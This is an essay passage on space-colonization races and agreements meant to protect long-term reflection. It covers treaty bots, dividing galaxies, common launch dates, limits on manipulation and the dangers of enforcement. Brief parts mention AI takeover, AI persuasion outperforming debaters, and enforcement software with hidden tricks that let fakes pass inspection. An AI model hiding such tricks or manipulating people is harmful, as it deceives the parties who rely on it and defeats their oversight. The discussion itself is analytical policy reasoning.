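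Colonies that can no longer exchange signals will still reach the same result if they all run the same program on the same starting records and the program uses no other input. Since they don't rely on messages, forged ones can't mislead them. But any flaw in the program would affect every colony, just as a mistake at home would, and the results would diverge if each colony added its own discoveries.

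Copying a procedure is also less useful than it seems. If it takes less than a few thousand years to run, the home civilization can run it once and send the result, which will overtake most of the probes. Copies make more sense if the procedure needs more time or computing power than home can spare, or as a check on messages. A colony that received a signed conclusion could run the procedure itself, and if the results matched, it could be fairly confident that nobody had tampered with the message.

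If the result sent from home didn't match the colony's own, the colony couldn't tell whether the message was forged, its own copy was damaged, or people at home had learned something new and rightly changed their minds. The founders would have to specify before launch which result should prevail, and a colony in the outer seven eighths could never ask them to reconsider.

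## Agreements that would limit the race

Many of the ways postponed reflection can fail come from hurry. Rivals burn galaxies for extra speed, skip checks on their successors and manipulate one another's supporters because they expect to fall behind if they don't. An agreement to limit the race would reduce that pressure and might even let everyone reflect before the first launch. But people with all the time they want can still share a blind spot or drift into bad habits of thought, and the most distant colonies would still be unable to send a question home.

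Whether parties would agree to limit a race depends on what they want. Carlsmith distinguishes races that leave every party worse off from races that some party likes. Two countries may build huge arsenals although both would rather have small ones and spend the savings on something else. A credible agreement helps both, and Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many races of this kind. Agents with locust-like values would reject such an agreement because they want to race. He compares holding back in the hope that they will too to cooperating with a leopard. Others can only stop such agents from arising or from growing strong.

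Neither description fits agents that use cruel strategies only because they never stopped to think. They have a reason to sign an agreement, but they won't see that reason until they do some of the reflection they skipped.

Constraining those who love the race could mean banning the creation of such agents, or limiting everyone's space settlement, reproduction, technology and military power. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Such constraints would also take great foresight, since the pressure to value power for its own sake operates within civilizations as well as between them. He still thinks the best futures need a good deal of constraint, at least on locust-like values.

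### What would stop competition from deciding

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied, as well as competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election. An evolutionary future could be good or bad under this definition.

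His historical example is farming. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse fed and sicker than the people they displaced. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity, or could have with Stone Age technology.

Competition can produce such a future by keeping advantageous practices in place indefinitely, or by changing what the competitors value. Assadi points out that if their values change, a later chance to stop competing and choose comes too late, because the race has already shaped the choice. A civilization that postpones reflection is counting on that later chance.

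He asks three questions in order. Is there a world government? If not, do separate powers coordinate strongly enough to rule out advantageous but unwanted behaviour? If they don't, does defence have a strong and stable advantage over attack? When all three answers are no, he finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future. If it is in fact unavoidable, its probability is at least

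P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who is 75% confident that each of the three conditions holds, even if the earlier ones fail, still has to accept a risk of 0.25³, or about 1.6%, not counting extinction and takeover by AI. Assadi wants to show that dismissing the risk requires very confident beliefs, and he recommends no particular numbers.

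But humanity can choose a future without reflecting on it, so a world government would protect reflection only if its rulers wanted it to. It could ban early launches and protect a long debate, or it could give its AI systems fixed goals in its first year and forbid anyone to reopen the question. On Assadi's account, the second government would also have let humanity choose its future, provided that some group of people picked the goals.

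Coordination among separate powers suits reflection better, because each can keep thinking in its own way while obeying shared limits. Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. The fishers monitored and enforced these rules themselves. Probes that may never meet twice can't easily monitor each other or enforce limits, so an agreement about space would have to rely mostly on controls applied before launch.

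Assadi expects coordination to become easier if people's values converge, which could happen because their disagreements are really about facts, or because careful thinkers reach similar conclusions. But much of that convergence would have to come from reflection, and people would first need an agreement limiting the race to have time to reflect.

A strong defensive advantage can protect a group without anyone else's agreement. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there kept their way of life because farmers couldn't come and displace them. Assadi suggests that groups following Shulman's plan of competing first and reflecting later could end up similarly secure. Until then, defence does little for them, because it doesn't slow the race for unclaimed systems or undo what the race has done to their values.

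### Making a promise binding

Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid fighting by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources. But the resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. Assadi uses this example to explain why rivals can fail to reach an agreement even when both are rational and well informed. Often they aren't well informed, because a country may be unable to prove its strength without showing an enemy how to overcome it.

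One remedy he discusses is for each party to deposit money that it loses if it cheats. Let g be what a cheat wins if nobody notices, e the deposit, and p the chance of being caught in time to prevent the gain. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × e > (1 − p) × g.

If cheating would win an extra quarter of the contested galaxies and inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, a deposit has to be worth about 3% of those galaxies to deter cheating. Nobody confined to one solar system owns anything that valuable. Deposits might secure smaller promises, such as letting inspectors in, but a promise about galaxies needs machinery that makes the promise hard to break.

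Rivals could build such machinery together, as "treaty bots" that enforce the agreement without taking further orders from either side. Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a trick in the design. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest about an imaginary disarmament treaty. Contestants had to write software that appeared to check whether an object was a real nuclear weapon but would approve fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Expert judges would read the code. The winning program changed how much data it compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass. The software of a self-replicating probe would be vastly longer, so a trick in it could be harder to find.

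Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because if those systems resemble today's, their code may be about as hard for them to interpret as our brains are for us.

Christiano is more hopeful. He expects strong global coordination before anyone settles space, and thinks people will probably have given up the rule that whoever arrives first becomes the owner. He also says he hasn't thought much about the details, and worries more about destructive technologies that will require coordination much sooner. Fast minds would have extra time before launch, which should help with complicated negotiations, but doesn't by itself let either side inspect the other's machines.

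### Dividing space in advance

If the galaxies were divided before anyone leaves, as MacAskill suggested, no one would lose out by starting late. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* considers rules of this kind, including allocating property in advance, especially promising, because seriously delaying expansion into space may need more international agreement than anyone can achieve.

Rivals will find it easiest to agree on shares before they know who would win. Suppose A and B both value resources by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. Each would then value a 50% chance of winning everything the same as a guaranteed quarter, and both would accept any division that gave each at least that. If A's chance of winning rises to 90%, A will want at least 81%, and B will settle for anything over 1%. They can still make a deal, but A would reject an equal split. A side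 that considers twice the resources twice as good gains nothing from certainty, so it would sign only to avoid the waste and destruction of a race.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It argues that being sure of 80% of the wealth that superintelligent AI could create is much better than having an 80% chance of all of it. Assadi warns that this preference depends on how quickly people become satisfied as they get richer, and that this aspect of human psychology could change.

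To verify that everyone is keeping to an agreed division of space, each side has to know where the other's probes are going and whether a probe that lands in the wrong region would give it up. Whoever has the earliest or fastest probes gains most by cheating. Christiano suggests that people could buy a share of every ship and send along a delegate they trust, perhaps a copy of the mind they would have used to deliberate at home. Anyone who wanted to cheat would then have to overcome the other owners' delegates, though delegates with no control over the ship could observe the cheating but not stop it.

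He doubts that anyone could understand the situation well enough to settle a final division directly. Two regions with the same number of galaxies might turn out to be very unequal, for instance if one is much harder to defend. He would rather the parties agree on a process of deliberation that they will all defer to and that is flexible enough to deal with surprises. This leaves more for reflection to decide, but it also gives each side a reason to influence the process later.

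### A common launch date

Both sides lose almost nothing if they wait equally long, but they have to verify that nobody launches early. A one-kilogram probe at half the speed of light carries more energy than the explosion of three million tonnes of TNT, so neighbours in the same solar system would probably notice a large launch. Preparations are easier to hide. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a nation that already had mines and factories in space might expand them slowly and secretly. Such a nation would gain the most by breaking the agreement, because it could launch many probes as soon as it stopped hiding.

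Between stars, discovering a breach may not help much. Suppose A launches early from D light years away, and B has probes ready and launches the moment it sees this. The light takes D years to arrive, so B starts D years late. With v now measured as a fraction of the speed of light, the formula for a late start gives B a share of

½ × (1 − v).

B's share does not depend on the distance. B gets 25% if the probes travel at half the speed of light, 5% at 90%, and 0.5% at 99%. The threat to launch in reply therefore deters only rivals with fairly slow probes. Within a single solar system, however, news of a launch arrives within minutes, before the cheat can launch more than a small part of its fleet, and the others may be able to disable its launchers.

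Christiano expects later ships to easily overtake any that leave before the technology is mature, so the parties may also have little to gain from breaking the agreement until quite late. They could use the time before then to design their inspections.

A launch date gives people time to reflect but doesn't make them use it that way. They might spend the wait building bigger launchers and trying to change each other's opinions. The date may also arrive before they have finished reflecting. If the launch requires everyone's consent instead, one party can block it forever.

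Forethought proposes milder terms for treaties on Earth. Travel beyond the solar system could require international agreement, and limits on claiming resources could start only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. It also suggests major commitments should expire unless the parties renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

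An agreement's term could depend on how much computation has taken place instead of on the calendar. This would matter if some of the parties thought very fast, since a mind running at 10,000 times human speed experiences 200,000 years in two decades. Expiry suits a ban on launches much better than a permission to launch, because the parties can renew a ban or let it lapse with every option still open, whereas the probes will already be gone when a permission runs out.

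### Limits on manipulation

An agreement not to manipulate people protects their reflection more directly than a launch date does, but it is much harder to verify because two honest people can disagree about whether a speech was misleading. Limits on the length and speed of messages would be easier to check, and in the persuasion experiments such limits removed the AI's lead over elite debaters. However, the side with the most computers or the best speakers gains by breaking the rules.

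Christiano expects people with such advantages to use them to prevent an agreement while they still can. He suggests the parties may want to make one fairly early if they start to suspect someone is manipulating their society's rules to gain power. A large society could also divide into communities with their own internal agreements.

Nobody has worked out the terms of such agreements. Wei Dai complained in 2021 that almost no one was studying how to define manipulation or enforce a ban on it. Christiano replied that the value people might lose through bad deliberation was comparable in importance to the problem of aligning AI, and guessed that work on deliberation received between a hundredth and a tenth as much investment.

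Enforcement could also damage the deliberation it is meant to protect. Inspectors would have to read private conversations and decide which arguments were fair. If most of them believed in filling the stars with happy people, they might sincerely think a good argument for leaving stars alone was a trick. Rules that apply regardless of a message's content, such as a word limit, avoid this danger but don't stop short lies.

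### Agreeing before the result is known

Alice and Bob, who deliberate while their AI systems compete, may not have time to settle their differences before one of them wins. Christiano suggests that they could quickly make a minimal agreement instead. They could promise to isolate themselves from news of the competition until they have reached a better agreement. Or they could promise that, long after the competition ends, they will accurately predict how they would have agreed to divide the resources if they had never seen the result, and divide them that way.

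It is hard to verify that neither side knows who has won. In the earlier example, cooperation raises Alice and Bob's combined resources from 1 to 1.2, and if neither knows who has won, they might agree to take 0.6 each. But if Alice secretly learns that she has won nine tenths of the resources, she can get 1.0 by delaying until the isolation ends. If she learns that she has lost, she should sign at once, because she would otherwise get 0.2. Each of them therefore gains by secretly finding out, although Bob might guess the result if Alice suddenly became reluctant to sign. Their AIs would also have to keep the result from them, while still protecting them from a war that one side might be visibly losing.

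The promise to follow a prediction doesn't require anyone to stay ignorant, but the winner gains by breaking it. If Alice won, she would have to hand over 0.4 to someone who could no longer punish her for refusing. The parties would need to build the transfer into both sets of AIs before the competition was decided, and check that neither side could remove it. They would also have to protect the records behind the prediction, since small changes to them could make the predicted Bob easier to satisfy.

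Either promise would make the terms of their compromise depend less on who won. Following the prediction would also keep any pride or resentment over the result from affecting those terms. Neither promise would stop persuasion from changing what Alice and Bob want before they agree, or ensure that they kept thinking well after they received their shares.

### The dangers of enforcement

An authority that can stop everyone else's launches can launch its own probes unopposed, so it may gain more than anyone else by breaking the agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how AI could make such an authority hard to remove. A dictator with automated soldiers and officials would no longer depend on human supporters who might desert him, and he could use the same surveillance that finds terrorists to find dissenters.

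Carlsmith worries that even without a dictator, there could be stagnation, incompetence, and guilds and monopolies that keep newcomers out. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. Such a state would end both the race and moral reflection. Assadi thinks promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government.

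How much of this risk is worth taking depends on how well deferral would work without an agreement. Suppose an agreement lets a civilization keep its share and reflect properly, but has a probability t of producing a tyranny that destroys all the value. If expanding first would preserve a fraction q of the value, the agreement is better only if

t < 1 − q.

The civilization can accept a risk of tyranny of up to 40% when q is 60%, but no more than 5% when q is 95%. These limits assume that the race itself can't lead to tyranny, which biases the comparison in favor of racing.

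An agreement can also lock in values before anyone has reflected on them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists treaty bots among the technologies that could do this, since they might enforce a commitment indefinitely. Suppose two groups divide the galaxies equally, half for happy people and half to be left untouched, and build bots to guard the border. A thousand years later, both groups conclude that they overlooked a third kind of mind with a strong claim to a share. Nobody can correct the mistake if the bots enforce only the original text. If the bots accept amendments that both groups approve, the groups can correct it, but either one can demand concessions in return for its consent.

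Christiano would restrict some kinds of binding commitment to prevent lock-in, but the promises he suggests to Alice and Bob have to be binding. The parties could reduce this conflict by committing to a procedure without fixing its results in advance. They would still have to settle some moral questions at the start, such as whether AI systems get a vote and who speaks for people not yet born.

Agreements also don't bind those who haven't joined them. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem returns whenever a civilization meets one from another planet, but he does not pursue it. When an audience member raised it with Carlsmith, he conceded that a civilization that had restrained itself would lose to fully developed power-seeking aliens, or end up in a wasteful arms race with them. He guesses that there are none within reach, because the most natural explanation for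 our not having seen any is that life is extremely rare.

How much the parties risk losing to outsiders depends on the terms of their agreement. By the earlier estimate, a shared delay of 10,000 years would lose them only about a thousandth of one percent of the region contested with a stranger whose starting time is unknown. A permanent limit on the speed of probes could lose them nearly everything. The parties could agree to end a ban on launches as soon as anyone sees strangers expanding, but if the strangers' probes travel at 99% of the speed of light, those who wait for that sign will get half of one percent.
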